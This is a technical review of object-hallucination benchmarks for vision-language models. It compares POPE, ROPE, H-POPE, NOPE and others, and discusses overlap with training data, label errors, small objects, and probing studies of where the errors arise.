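Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced MMHal-Bench in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023). They had found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes disagreed with its own detailed descriptions, so they wrote realistic questions instead and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The photographs come from Open Images' validation and test sets. *Socratic Questioning* (2025), a paper on visual reasoning, describes this choice as a precaution against data leakage. The questions cover COCO's 12 main groups of objects, so the subjects are less new than the photographs.

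MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, 12 for each of eight question types. If a model hallucinates on half of them, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points. Only one type is specifically about absent objects, and each error changes the score for that type by more than eight points. Sun and colleagues also kept questions that a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA got wrong, which inflates the failure rate of LLaVA models, as in DASH-B. The benchmark can show that a model improved a lot, as Sun and colleagues' own model did, but it produces too few errors to trace their causes.

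HaloQuest, from 2024, has about 7,700 questions on Open Images photographs and generated images. Many of its questions have a false premise, meaning they assume something that isn't in the picture. In an example from Sun and colleagues' paper, the question asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the photograph showed a parked motorcycle with no rider. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with more training data answered that it was a man.

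In HaloQuest, a person who wrote or checked the question determined that the object is absent, which is more reliable than inferring absence from a missing label. But a patching experiment needs a failure and a success with the same question, and these are hard to find because the wording varies so much. Augustin and colleagues consider HaloQuest too small for statistics on specific kinds of error. The criticism is fair for studying why models report one particular object, but 7,700 questions are enough for an average score.

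In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models to write 29,500 questions whose correct answer is "none" or an equivalent. Most of the questions appear to be about photographs from Open Images. All ten models they tested, none newer than 2023, scored below 10%.

A score below 10% on NOPE isn't comparable to the much higher scores on POPE, because NOPE measures whether a model rejects a false premise as well as whether it sees the object. A model that has learned to answer "What is the man holding?" with the name of an object has rarely had a reason to reply "nothing", but it might still answer "no" if asked whether the man is holding a racket. Lovenia and colleagues found more hallucination when the question was about an object that fits the scene, which agrees with results on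 POPE's adversarial split. NOPE has enough questions to be useful if someone tests current models on it, preferably also asking a yes/no version of each question.

### Visual Genome and web images

Jing and colleagues built QA-VisualGenome from Visual Genome's annotations. Its yes/no questions are about attributes ("Is the dog red in the image?") and relations ("Is the dog standing on the table?") rather than existence. The paper doesn't give the total number of questions.

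LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 64.7% on QA-VisualGenome's attribute questions and 67.6% on its relation questions, well below its 85% to 87% on POPE. Much of the gap may have little to do with vision. Jing and colleagues also gave LLaVA's language model the annotations as text instead of the image. Given the objects, the 7-billion-parameter version scored at least 99.7% on every POPE split. Given the objects, attributes and relations, it scored only 68.3% on QA-VisualGenome's attribute questions and 63.2% on its relation questions.

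A model that is given the annotations and still gets a third of the questions wrong may process a long list of facts poorly, or the annotations may not determine the answers. Jing and colleagues made the "no" questions by picking a random attribute or relation. If an annotator called a dog "brown" and the random attribute is "small", the dog may well be both, in which case "no" is the wrong answer.

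The larger LLaVA does even worse, with 56.0% on attributes and 56.4% on relations. If half of the questions have the answer "yes", its F1 scores imply that it also answers "yes" to about 85% of the others, so its low scores mostly reflect a bias toward "yes".

MMVP, another small benchmark, uses images from ImageNet and LAION. Its developers looked for pairs of clearly different images that CLIP represents almost identically. Huang and colleagues found the starting images for VHTest the same way. MMVP has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (Liu, Deng and Zach, 2025) classes the questions as covering categories, attributes and relations. In the original scoring, a model gets credit only if it is right on both images in a pair, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4V got 38.7% in early 2024, while people got 95.7%.

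The pairs are attractive for tracing because they isolate what the vision encoder misses. If the encoder gives the language model nearly the same vectors for both pictures, no later layer can recover the difference. But few of the questions are about whether an object is present, and 150 pairs are too few to study one kind of error.

### Pascal VOC and CLEVR

Researchers still look for test images outside COCO, though usually to use alongside it. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Pascal VOC and POPE for questions about whether an object is present. VOC is an older collection of Flickr photographs with 20 object categories, all of which are also in COCO. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines COCO and POPE with CLEVR and Objects365, which has 365 categories.

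Both papers test ways of detecting a hallucination from a model's internal signals, so their scores don't say how often the models hallucinate. They can still reveal something about the test sets. One of the simplest signals is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next word. Wen and colleagues report how well it separates wrong answers from right ones, as an AUC:

| Model | POPE | Pascal VOC |
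|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.8% | 90.9% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 83.2% | 89.9% |

All three models' errors are easier to recognise on VOC, possibly because its labels are cleaner. VOC's annotators looked for only 20 kinds of object in each photograph, so they presumably missed fewer. When annotators miss an object, POPE can mark a model's correct "yes" as wrong, and if the model was confident, no signal inside it can identify the answer as a mistake. Different rules for choosing the absent objects could also explain the result. Relabelling a few hundred of the errors on each set would help to show which explanation is right.

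CLEVR's images are computer renderings of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Their labels are certain because the program that draws each scene also records every object in it. Lai and colleagues use CLEVR for questions about colour, material and position. Its code is public, so anyone can render new scenes with known answers at almost no cost. But nothing in these scenes suggests a particular missing object, as a kitchen or street would, so they can't test whether a model reports a truck because it sees a bus.

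### Why "not COCO" doesn't mean "unseen"

The table shows where each test's images come from and any known use of the same source in training. "None known" means nobody seems to have reported shared images. A search might still find a few, since most of these photographs come from Flickr, as COCO's do.

| Test | Source of the images | Overlap with COCO | Known use of the source in training |
|---|---|---|---|
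| AMBER | COCO's 2014 test set, Unsplash | An unstated share, all from the test set | Some COCO test images are in LAION |
| MMHal-Bench | Open Images (validation and test) | None known | PaliGemma, LLaVA-1.5 |
| HaloQuest | Open Images, generated images | None known | PaliGemma, LLaVA-1.5 (Open Images) |
| NOPE | Apparently Open Images | None known | PaliGemma, LLaVA-1.5 |
| MMVP | ImageNet, LAION | Copies of some COCO images in LAION | Image classifiers, vision encoders |
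| QA-VisualGenome | Visual Genome | About half, counting only COCO's labelled images | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP |
| Pascal VOC | Flickr | None known | Object detectors |
| CLEVR | Computer renderings | None | Public instruction collections such as The Cauldron |

Visual Genome is the clearest case of overlap with training data, because LLaVA-1.5 probably trained on most of its images. A low score for LLaVA-1.5 on QA-VisualGenome therefore can't be attributed to unfamiliar photographs. Liu and colleagues describe A-OKVQA and GQA as "out-of-distribution datasets", although LLaVA-1.5, one of the models they test, trained on both.

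Whether Open Images photographs are unseen depends on the model and on the part of the collection. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data includes about 22,000 captions from TextCaps, a dataset of photographs with visible writing taken from Open Images' training set. MMHal-Bench uses images from the validation and test sets, so this overlap doesn't include them. According to Augustin and colleagues, PaliGemma's developers used Open Images to train it to say whether an object is present. Even if they used only the training set, PaliGemma was trained on almost the same task that object-hallucination benchmarks test, with photographs from the same source.

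Nobody knows which web photographs a model trained on. DASH-B takes its "no" images from ReLAION-5B, a collection that exists mainly for training models, and MMVP takes some images from a related collection. It would be wrong to call a photograph from either collection unseen, even if it appears there only with a vague caption.

A street photograph from Open Images looks much like one from COCO, even if the model has never seen it. Such photographs are useful for checking whether an explanation depends on memorised images, but they are little help in judging how a model handles unfamiliar scenes.

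### When a missing label doesn't mean a missing object

COCO's annotators looked for all 80 categories in every image, which is why few of POPE's "no" labels are wrong. Open Images has boxes for 600 categories, but its annotators didn't check every photograph for all 600. Visual Genome's annotators described whatever they noticed. In both datasets, an object may therefore be in an image without being labeled.

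How much this matters depends on the object. Let π be the share of similar scenes that contain it, and *m* the chance that annotators leave it unlabelled when it is there. Then

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{unlabelled}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 40% of office photographs contain a chair. If annotators miss 5% of the chairs, about 3% of the offices with no chair label still contain one. If they miss half, 25% do. For an object found in only 1% of office photographs, missing half makes about 0.5% of the "no" labels wrong. Incomplete labels therefore do little harm when a test picks absent objects at random, but they cause many wrong "no" labels when it picks the most plausible ones, which models also tend to hallucinate.

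Results from Jing and colleagues may show this happening. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE-NoCaps, which applies POPE's rules to NoCaps, a captioning dataset with photographs from Open Images. Accuracy on the adversarial split was 74.8%, compared with 85.1% for COCO. With accuracy *A* and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, the published scores also give recall and TNR:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F1\,(1-A)}{1-F1} \qquad \text{TNR} = 2A - \text{recall}$$

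Recall on NoCaps comes out at 74% to 75% on all three splits, as it should if they share the same "yes" questions. On the random split, the model still rejects about 96% of the absent objects. The difference from COCO appears when the absent objects are likely ones:

| Split | TNR, COCO | TNR, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 96% | 84% |
| Adversarial | 93% | 75% |

On the adversarial split, the model seems to hallucinate three and a half times as often on NoCaps as on COCO. The difference may be real, because the photographs are less familiar or the list of objects is different, but incomplete labels would produce the same pattern. For example, if 26% of the supposedly absent objects were in the pictures, the model would get its NoCaps score by answering "yes" to 74% of those objects and to 7% of the objects that really were absent, which is its COCO rate.

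That share of wrong labels is high compared with about 2% in POPE's adversarial split. Objects that annotators miss also tend to be hard to see, so the model would probably confirm fewer than 74% of them, and the share would have to be even higher. However, the most frequent labels in Open Images include things like trees and clothing, which appear in many photographs whether or not anyone labelled them. Both explanations probably contribute. Two people could check 200 of the adversarial "no" questions in an afternoon and estimate the share of wrong labels to within about six percentage points.

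A benchmark can avoid the problem by using Open Images. An image classifier proposed labels for each photograph, and people then checked whether the proposed objects were there. The published files give confirmed objects a positive label and rejected objects a verified negative label. All other objects are unknown. A benchmark can restrict its "no" questions to verified negatives, so that somebody has looked for each object and not found it.

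In the 2018 release, the 41,620 validation photographs have about 186,000 verified negatives, or between four and five each. If a strong model answered "yes" to 5% of the negatives, there would be over 9,000 apparent failures.

Verified negatives should also be harder than random ones. The classifier proposed these objects because something in the picture looked like them or usually appears with them, and the same thing may well mislead a VLM. Close lookalikes, which DASH discards, would remain in the set. However, the selection reflects the weaknesses of one classifier. People also make mistakes when verifying labels, and some cases are debatable. The failures would therefore still need checking before being traced, but far fewer of them should turn out to be correct answers.

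For PaliGemma, verified negatives from the training set would be a poor choice because its developers may have used those labels. Negatives from the validation and test sets are safer.

### Getting photographs that a model hasn't seen

The most direct way to get unseen images is to take new photographs. For ObjectNet, a 2019 test for image classifiers, crowd workers photographed about 50,000 household objects in their own homes, from unusual angles and in unusual places. The licence forbids training on the pictures. Anyone can download the set and repeat an experiment, but only the licence stops a developer from training on it, and a web crawler could collect the pictures without checking the licence.

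A benchmark may have new images, but not in the part used to test hallucination. *Socratic Questioning* notes that many of the images in MME, a broad benchmark with 14 tasks, were newly collected to avoid leakage. But the MME questions that hallucination papers mostly use, on existence, count, position and colour, are about COCO photographs.

Another option is to collect photographs dated after a model's training, as Wu, Lin and colleagues did on Flickr for their membership-inference test. This is cheap and gives a wide variety of scenes. But a picture uploaded in 2024 could have been on another website since 2015. Many photographers also don't allow redistribution, so a benchmark may only be able to publish links. It will then lose images as people delete them, and after a few years nobody will be able to run exactly the same test.

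Dated sets also can no longer be assumed unseen once developers release newer models. LiveBench, part of the LMMs-Eval evaluation toolkit, deals with this by regularly taking new material from news and forum websites. Scores from different months are then hard to compare because the questions have changed. Running a few old models on every new edition would show how much of the difference comes from the questions.

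If a model scores lower on new photographs than on POPE, that doesn't show that it did worse because the photographs were unseen, since they might also be harder. In 2019, researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set from Flickr photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifiers on the old set were still the best on the new one, and the researchers thought that slightly harder images were a more likely cause of the drop than overfitting to the old test.

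Private test sets don't expire, but they are the worst option for tracing errors. Often only the answers are private. MMBench, a general benchmark for VLMs, publishes its test images, and researchers upload a model's replies to a server that returns a score. COCO does much the same with its test set. Researchers learn how many answers were wrong but not which ones, so they can't trace individual errors.

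If the images are private as well, the organisers have to run the model themselves, which for a commercial model means sending the images to its developer. They can keep everything on their own machines if the model is open, but they would also have to run any tracing code for other people, who couldn't look at the photographs behind a result. If the organisers published a hash of each image when they made the set, and the images a year or two later, others could at least check that nobody had changed the test in the meantime.

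Tracing requires access to a model's weights, which makes it much easier to ensure that images are unseen than it is for leaderboards. Released weights can't change, so a photograph taken after their release can't have been in the training data, even if the developers haven't disclosed that data. Publishing the photograph doesn't spoil the test for that model, so other researchers can use the same photographs and weights indefinitely, though later models would need new photographs.

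The number of photographs needed is manageable. Ovis2-8B wrongly answers "yes" to 7.6% of the "no" questions in POPE's corrected adversarial split. At that rate, asking about three plausible absent objects per new photograph would give 100 failures from about 440 photographs. Getting the 600 pairs needed to find a weak effect among all the attention heads would take about 2,600 photographs. Someone would have to look at each photograph and name the objects, as AMBER's annotators did. A second person would need to check only the questions that the model answered with "yes", since only those answers can be hallucinations.

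## Do crowded scenes, small objects and questions about several objects bring failures back?

Harder scenes and questions make even strong models fail often, but many of the new errors aren't object hallucinations. In a test with five kinds of object per image, GPT-4o misnames nearly half of the objects. In another test, GPT-5 gets about a quarter of the questions about smaller objects wrong. The models often overlook an object or confuse it with something similar. Researchers studying why models report absent objects have to separate these errors from those in which the scene suggested the wrong answer.

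### Naming five objects at once: ROPE

Chen and colleagues built ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation) to test models on several objects at once. They draw numbered red boxes around five objects in a photograph and ask the model to choose a class for each box from a list of 50, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The model has to reply in a fixed format, and a program checks its answers against the labels.

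The roughly 4,700 images come from COCO and ADE20K, a collection of scenes with detailed labels. Chen and colleagues ignored objects whose boxes cover less than 1% of the image, so ROPE contains no very small objects. They divided the images into four sets:

- In the same-class set, all five objects belong to one class (AAAAA).
- In the different-class set, every object belongs to a different class (ABCDE).
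- In the adversarial set, four objects of one class come before one of another (AAAAB).
- In the "wild" set, the five objects are a random choice.

For comparison, they also asked about each object in a separate prompt. The table gives the share of objects that models named correctly in images from the unseen half of the benchmark, first when asked about all five together and then one at a time.

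| Model | Wild | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.6% / 34.9% | 68.1% / 64.4% | 10.3% / 16.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 27.6% / 42.7% | 63.1% / 71.9% | 8.4% / 23.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 29.3% / 51.7% | 79.4% / 77.9% | 17.7% / 30.8% |
| GPT-4V | 45.5% / 47.3% | 63.1% / 64.9% | 34.2% / 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% / 63.5% | 80.3% / 79.8% | 54.5% / 53.7% |

LLaVA-NeXT-34B scores 22 points lower on the wild set when asked about five objects together than when asked about them one at a time, while GPT-4o scores almost the same. The effect that ROPE was designed to show had therefore already almost disappeared in the strongest model tested in 2024. GPT-4o still has difficulty naming the objects, failing on 46% of the different-class objects even when asked about them one at a time.

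There seem to be no published ROPE scores for models newer than GPT-4o. In their 2025 paper on POPEv2, Li, Zhou and colleagues report that LLaVA-NeXT-7B scores 30.7% on the wild set and 66.7% on the same-class set, close to the original result. Their unlearning method, Obliviate, raised these scores by 0.1 and 0.2 points. They present this as evidence that the method also works for several objects, but the gain on the wild set is smaller than that set's sampling error, which is about half a point or more.

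### Seen and unseen images in ROPE

Chen and colleagues separated images from the training splits of COCO and ADE20K, which they call "seen", from images in the validation splits. These are the scores on the wild set:

| Model | Together, seen → unseen | One at a time, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 31.3% → 30.6% | 35.3% → 34.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 31.5% → 27.6% | 43.1% → 42.7% |
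| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 40.0% → 29.3% | 55.1% → 51.7% |
| GPT-4V | 53.8% → 45.5% | 55.9% → 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% → 63.3% | 60.8% → 63.5% |

The advantage on seen images is largest for LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the biggest LLaVA-NeXT model, and Chen and colleagues suggest that larger language models may be better at memorising images. But remembering the photographs should also help the model when it answers about one object at a time, and its advantage on those questions shrinks from 11 points to 3, while GPT-4o does worse on seen images than on unseen ones.

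The two groups also don't cleanly separate seen images from unseen ones. About half of the wild images come from ADE20K, which isn't part of LLaVA-1.5's published instruction data, so models in that family may never have trained on the "seen" half of ADE20K. But many COCO validation images are probably in LLaVA's training data through Visual Genome. The different-class scores are even harder to compare, because COCO supplies 31% of the unseen images in that set and at least half of the seen ones.

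### What counts as an error in ROPE

ROPE counts every wrong class as a hallucination, whatever caused the error. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V correctly confirms that there is a whisk to the left of a knife, but calls the whisk a fork when it has to name both objects. The model may have answered "fork" because forks often lie next to knives or because a whisk looks a bit like a fork, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. In other images, the wrong class may belong to an object elsewhere in the picture.

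The adversarial set more clearly isolates one cause, the model's tendency to repeat an earlier class. The researchers use teacher forcing, inserting the correct class for each earlier object before the model names the next one. By the third object of the same class, LLaVA-NeXT-7B is almost always right. The fifth object belongs to another class, and the model names it correctly in none of the 334 unseen images, nearly always repeating the earlier class. When asked about that object separately, it is right 23.4% of the time.

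That makes 78 images in which the model recognises the object when asked about it alone but fails after reading four identical answers. These are good pairs for activation patching because the photograph and the object are the same in both runs. But the error comes from the preceding text, and the class that the model repeats is in the image. A component found this way might therefore explain why models repeat earlier answers, but not why they report objects that are absent from the image.

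Some low scores have nothing to do with vision. Yi-VL-34B scores 0.5% on the wild set when asked about one object at a time, well below chance, and 7.8% when asked about all five. Chen and colleagues saw models without conversational training copy the list of classes in order or repeat the first one. When the researchers filled in the answer format and let the model supply only the classes, IDEFICS rose from 0.4% to 9.0%. Anyone collecting failures from ROPE should therefore use the filled-in format and discard models that score near 2%.

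### From objects to attributes: H-POPE

*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) extended POPE's yes/no questions to colour, material and shape. It used up to 994 photographs from COCO's 2014 validation set, which is also POPE's source, with two questions about objects and four about attributes for each.

False attributes come from POPE's three rules or from a new image-based rule, which takes an attribute from another object in the same picture. For example, if a green tree stands beside a road sign, the model is asked whether the sign is green. The table gives accuracy on objects, then on attributes.

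| Rule for the "no" questions | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.9% / 66.6% | 85.8% / 72.2% |
| Popular | 84.6% / 72.4% | 85.2% / 72.5% |
| Adversarial, by frequency | 74.6% / 64.5% | 75.2% / 67.4% |
| Adversarial, image-based | 75.1% / 64.8% | 74.3% / 64.1% |

Attributes are clearly harder than objects for both LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Only InstructBLIP is noticeably less accurate on image-based attributes, by about three points. LLaVA does slightly worse under the frequency rule than under the image-based rule, and mPLUG-Owl does worst under the random rule. These results don't support Pham and Schott's statement that the image-based rule gives every model its worst accuracy. The evidence that models attach one object's colour to another is therefore fairly weak.

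The errors also include many wrong denials. If half of the questions have the answer "yes", accuracy *A* and the share of "yes" answers *Y* determine the two kinds of error:

$$\text{recall} = A + Y - 0.5 \qquad \text{TNR} = A - Y + 0.5$$

For random attributes, InstructBLIP answers "yes" 37% of the time. It therefore denies about 41% of the true attributes and confirms about 15% of the false ones. LLaVA makes each mistake about a third of the time.

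Some of the denials are differences in naming. In a sample conversation, the model answers a question about whether a fence is made of iron by saying that it is made of metal. H-POPE counts this as an error because the labels include both materials. POPE has the same problem with COCO's scooters and motorcycles, but it is probably more common with attributes such as material and shape.

Pham and Schott also mapped which image patches contributed most to LLaVA's answers. In their examples, these patches were often on the right object, and their locations were mostly the same for correct and wrong answers.

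### Small objects

Object size can only be measured for objects that are in the picture, so a curve of error against size shows how often a model overlooks or misidentifies them but gives no direct information about false positives. POPE is fairly easy in terms of object size. According to *ORIC* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of objects in unexpected surroundings, 37% of POPE's objects are large and 28% are small, while in COCO as a whole 24% are large and 41% are small.

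Current models still do worse on smaller objects. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) includes a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the only listed object that appears in the image. The images come from ADE20K and SA-1B, a large set of photographs with outlined objects. The columns show how much of the image the object covers.

| Model | Up to 30% | 30% to 60% | Over 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
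| GPT-5 | 73.6% | 90.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.7% | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61.2% | 76.4% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.9% | 80.7% | 80.7% |

These errors look like hallucinations because every wrong choice names an object that is supposedly absent, but some may occur only because the model has to choose an answer. If it overlooks the right object, only wrong choices remain. A "none of these" option would show how many of these errors the model still makes when it can decline to pick an object. The first group is also very broad, since it includes objects that fill a quarter of the picture, which are not small.

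In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested whether size causes the errors. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, and grouped the questions by how much of the image the answer's bounding box covers. They then gave the model an enlarged crop of that box along with the whole photograph.

| Model | Under 0.5% of the image | 0.5% to 5% | Over 5% |
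|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.4% → 70.0% | 47.7% → 65.4% | 50.7% → 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% → 70.4% | 65.1% → 75.5% | 68.6% → 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% → 75.6% | 72.8% → 81.3% | 69.2% → 71.7% |

Cropping helps most when the text is small, which is good evidence that size matters. However, cropping also shows the model where the answer is and removes competing text. With cropping, LLaVA-1.5 does better on the smallest answers than on the largest, so restored detail can't be the whole explanation.

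### Clutter and resolution

Small objects tend to be in crowded images, so the two effects are hard to separate. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions from GQA into five groups by the size of the relevant area. The gap between groups was 7.3 points for GPT-4V and 16.7 for BLIP-2. But images in the smallest group contained 19.2 other objects on average, compared with 14.6 in the largest.

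They then separated these factors with numbers printed on a white background. All five open models, and people too, had trouble reading digits less than about 8 pixels tall. Above that threshold, more detail brought little improvement. With detail held constant, enlarging the digits still helped most models, though not Qwen-VL-Chat, whose training included a lot of text recognition. Adding other numbers to the picture reduced accuracy. This is the cleanest evidence that clutter alone causes errors, but reading digits is a very different task from noticing a chair in a restaurant.

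ROPE gives some evidence about ordinary scenes. LLaVA-NeXT-13B made errors more often in images with more kinds of object, but object size made no clear difference. The lack of a size effect isn't surprising, because ROPE leaves out objects that cover less than 1% of the image.

Input resolution largely determines how small an object a model can detect. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every photograph to 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches. An object that covers 0.1% of a 12-megapixel photograph has about 12,000 pixels, which is plenty for a person to recognize it. After shrinking, it has about 113 pixels and fills less than one patch. Doubling the width and height of the input would help, but it quadruples the number of patches, and attention between them then takes about 16 times as much computation.

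The POPEv2 scores are consistent with a benefit from higher resolution, but they don't isolate its effect. All eight models that adjust their input resolution to the image rejected at least 64% of the covered objects. The three LLaVA-1.5 models, one of which combines two vision encoders, rejected 49% to 53%.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5's attention to choose where to crop each image, without changing the model itself. This raised its accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3% on V*, a test of small details in very large photographs, but only from 85.3% to 87.3% on POPE. Cropping thus corrected about a third of the errors on V* and about an eighth of those on POPE. The extra detail from cropping can't fix a wrong label in the benchmark, and it may do little when the model bases its answer on the rest of the scene.

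V* may be close to saturation. *SpecLook* (2026), which uses a small model to predict which parts of an image a larger one should process, reports 92.7% on it. Small details in large images therefore cause failures less reliably than they did in 2024, at least for systems that can zoom in.

### Telling poor perception from misleading context

*Watch Closely* (2025) names limited perception and too much reliance on the language model's priors as the two main causes of object hallucination. It adds that the two are often entangled, because one perceptual error in a caption can lead the language model to add others. They are easier to separate in a single yes/no answer. The table shows what to expect from each cause when a model wrongly reports a truck in a street scene.

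| Test | If the model misperceives something | If the scene suggests a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Add an enlarged crop of the suspicious area | The error usually disappears | The error usually remains |
| Blank out everything except that area | The error remains | The error usually disappears |
| Read the encoder with a linear probe | The probe also detects a truck | The probe detects no truck |
| Describe the rest of the scene in words, without the image | The model leans towards "no" | The model leans towards "yes" |

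The first two tests work best together, because an ordinary crop both adds detail and removes context. Suppose the "yes" logit exceeds the "no" logit by 1.5 for the whole photograph. If adding a sharp crop of a distant van lowers this margin to −0.5, the model probably mistook the van for a truck. If the crop leaves the margin at 1.3 but blanking out the surroundings lowers it to −1.0, the surroundings more likely caused the "yes". As with edited images, both tests need a control, such as a crop of empty road or a blanked-out area elsewhere.

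Finding the suspicious area is harder for an absent object than for a present one. Attention can suggest a candidate, but it can't show that the model perceived the area correctly. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues divided the attention for each question by the attention when the model was asked for a general description, which removed attention that doesn't depend on the question. They then compared the box containing the answer with the average for boxes of the same size. In most layers, that box got more attention than average, by about as much when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. Similar attention maps for a success and a failure therefore aren't evidence that the same thing happened in both.

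Li, Zhou and colleagues' probing experiment shows how the third test works. They used 7,000 COCO images to train probes to detect dogs from LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations, then tested the probes on 177 images in which a black patch covered the dog. The least accurate probe they report was right on 94.9% of these, and the model's own answers were right on 80.8%. The probe made 9 errors and the model made 34, so in at least 25 of the model's errors the activations contained enough information for a correct "no".

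This is evidence against poor perception, but the probe only had to tell a dog from a black patch, which is easier than telling a truck from a similar-looking van. The experiment also covers only one category and doesn't test small objects. To test the truck case, a researcher would train the probe on ordinary images with and without trucks, including many of vans and buses, and then apply it to the failures.

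Asking without the image measures what the words alone suggest. A blank image tests only the model's general tendency to say "yes" about trucks. A written list of the other objects, such as a bus, a car and a traffic light, tests whether that combination is enough to suggest a truck. Neither result proves that the model relied on the same association when it had the photograph, so the evidence is strongest when several of the tests agree. ROPE's teacher forcing is the closest published experiment, and it shows that text can override the picture even when the model has it.

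### Which harder tests produce hallucinations

Splitting the errors into overlooked and invented objects shows large differences between tests. The figures in the table come from applying the H-POPE formulas to published scores for three open models. *MIHBench* (2025) has yes/no questions that involve several images.

| Test and model | Present objects denied | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|
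| POPE, Phi-3.5-Vision | 19% | 8% |
| ORIC, Phi-3.5-Vision | 41% | 23% |
| MIHBench existence questions, Qwen2.5-VL | 48% | 8% |
| MIHBench existence questions, InternVL2.5 | 43% | 9% |

Questions about several images mainly make these models overlook things, and the added difficulty produces few hallucinations. Qwen2.5-VL answers "no" to nearly half of the correct statements about existence in MIHBench, but its rate of wrong "yes" answers is about what one would expect on POPE. On the counting questions, it answers "yes" only 10.5% of the time.

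Strong closed models also have trouble with several images. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 64.4%, GPT-5 scores 63.1% and the average of 29 models is 36.1%. These are overall accuracies, which don't show how many of the errors are hallucinations. If the errors resemble those in MIHBench, a large share could be oversights.

ORIC looks more useful. Phi-3.5-Vision reports absent objects nearly three times as often on ORIC as on POPE, although it also overlooks twice as many present ones. Unexpected surroundings could explain both changes, because they make present objects seem unlikely and absent ones seem plausible. ORIC's objects are also smaller than POPE's, with 45% small and 14% large, which could account for part of the increase in overlooked objects. Format failures also affect this comparison. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision never answers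 "yes" on either benchmark, so its perfect TNR isn't evidence about its vision.

In AutoHallusion, models make more errors when the inserted object is smaller. These extra errors are probably oversights too, since Wu, Guan and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of encoding small objects in image tokens.

Zooming in can itself cause hallucinations. *SpecLook* reports results on POPE's adversarial split for DeepEyes-7B, an agent that examines parts of the image in several steps. The model answered "no" for 292 objects labelled as present when it answered once from the whole image, and wrongly answered "yes" 428 times when it zoomed in repeatedly. SpecLook-Fast, a variant that avoids most of this zooming, reduced the wrong "yes" answers to 153.

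The zooming agent must therefore have wrongly answered "yes" to at least 275 questions that SpecLook-Fast correctly answered "no". Wrong and debatable labels affect only about 140 "no" questions in that split, so most of the 275 should be real hallucinations. They would be good cases to trace, because both systems answered the same question about the same photograph. The agent works through several steps and crops, though, so a researcher would first have to find the step at which its answer changed to "yes".

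## Do causes found on COCO images hold on unseen images?

Nobody seems to have identified a cause of hallucination on COCO photographs from a model's training data and then shown that it has the same effect on photographs the model hasn't seen. Most studies use COCO images both to look for causes and to test them. The few results from other photographs are mixed. A steering vector that greatly reduced false positives on COCO didn't reduce them on the harder GQA questions. Retraining a vision encoder reduced them slightly on both COCO and Open Images photographs.

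### Where studies looked and where they tested

Five studies point to different parts of the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors on POPEv2 to the output head. In V-SEAM, Wang and colleagues point to particular attention heads. *Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) removes a few directions from the upper layers. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) adds one fixed vector to the activations of one layer. Jing and colleagues attribute hallucinations to the vision encoder and the projector, not to the language model.

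| Suspected cause or point of repair | Images used to find it | Hallucination tests on COCO images | Tests on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output head | COCO | POPEv2, POPE, captions | 96 questions on Open Images (MMHal-Bench) |
| Attention heads | GQA | POPE | GQA itself |
| Directions in the upper layers | Apparently COCO | CHAIR, POPE | 24 varied images (LLaVA-Bench) |
| One steering vector | One image, probably from COCO | CHAIR, POPE, the A-OKVQA version of POPE | The GQA version of POPE |
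| Vision encoder and projector | COCO, Visual Genome | POPE | POPE-NoCaps (Open Images) |

All five studies used LLaVA-1.5, which was trained on COCO and on most of the photographs used in GQA. Of the images in the last column, only the Open Images photographs and the 24 varied images are likely to be absent from its training data.

### Can a probe show which part is at fault?

Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute hallucination to the output head because their probes for detecting a dog did better than LLaVA-1.5-7B's own answers when a black patch covered the dog. They probed the vision encoder, the projector and layers 1, 16 and 32 of the language model, with separate probes for the image and text positions.

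Probes on the image positions were right on 100% of the 177 test images at first and on 94.9% at the deepest layer. Probes on the text positions improved after one layer and stayed more accurate in deeper layers. The model's own answers were right on only 80.8% of the images. Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model's activations encode that the dog is gone, and that this information is lost when the output head turns the last activations into words.

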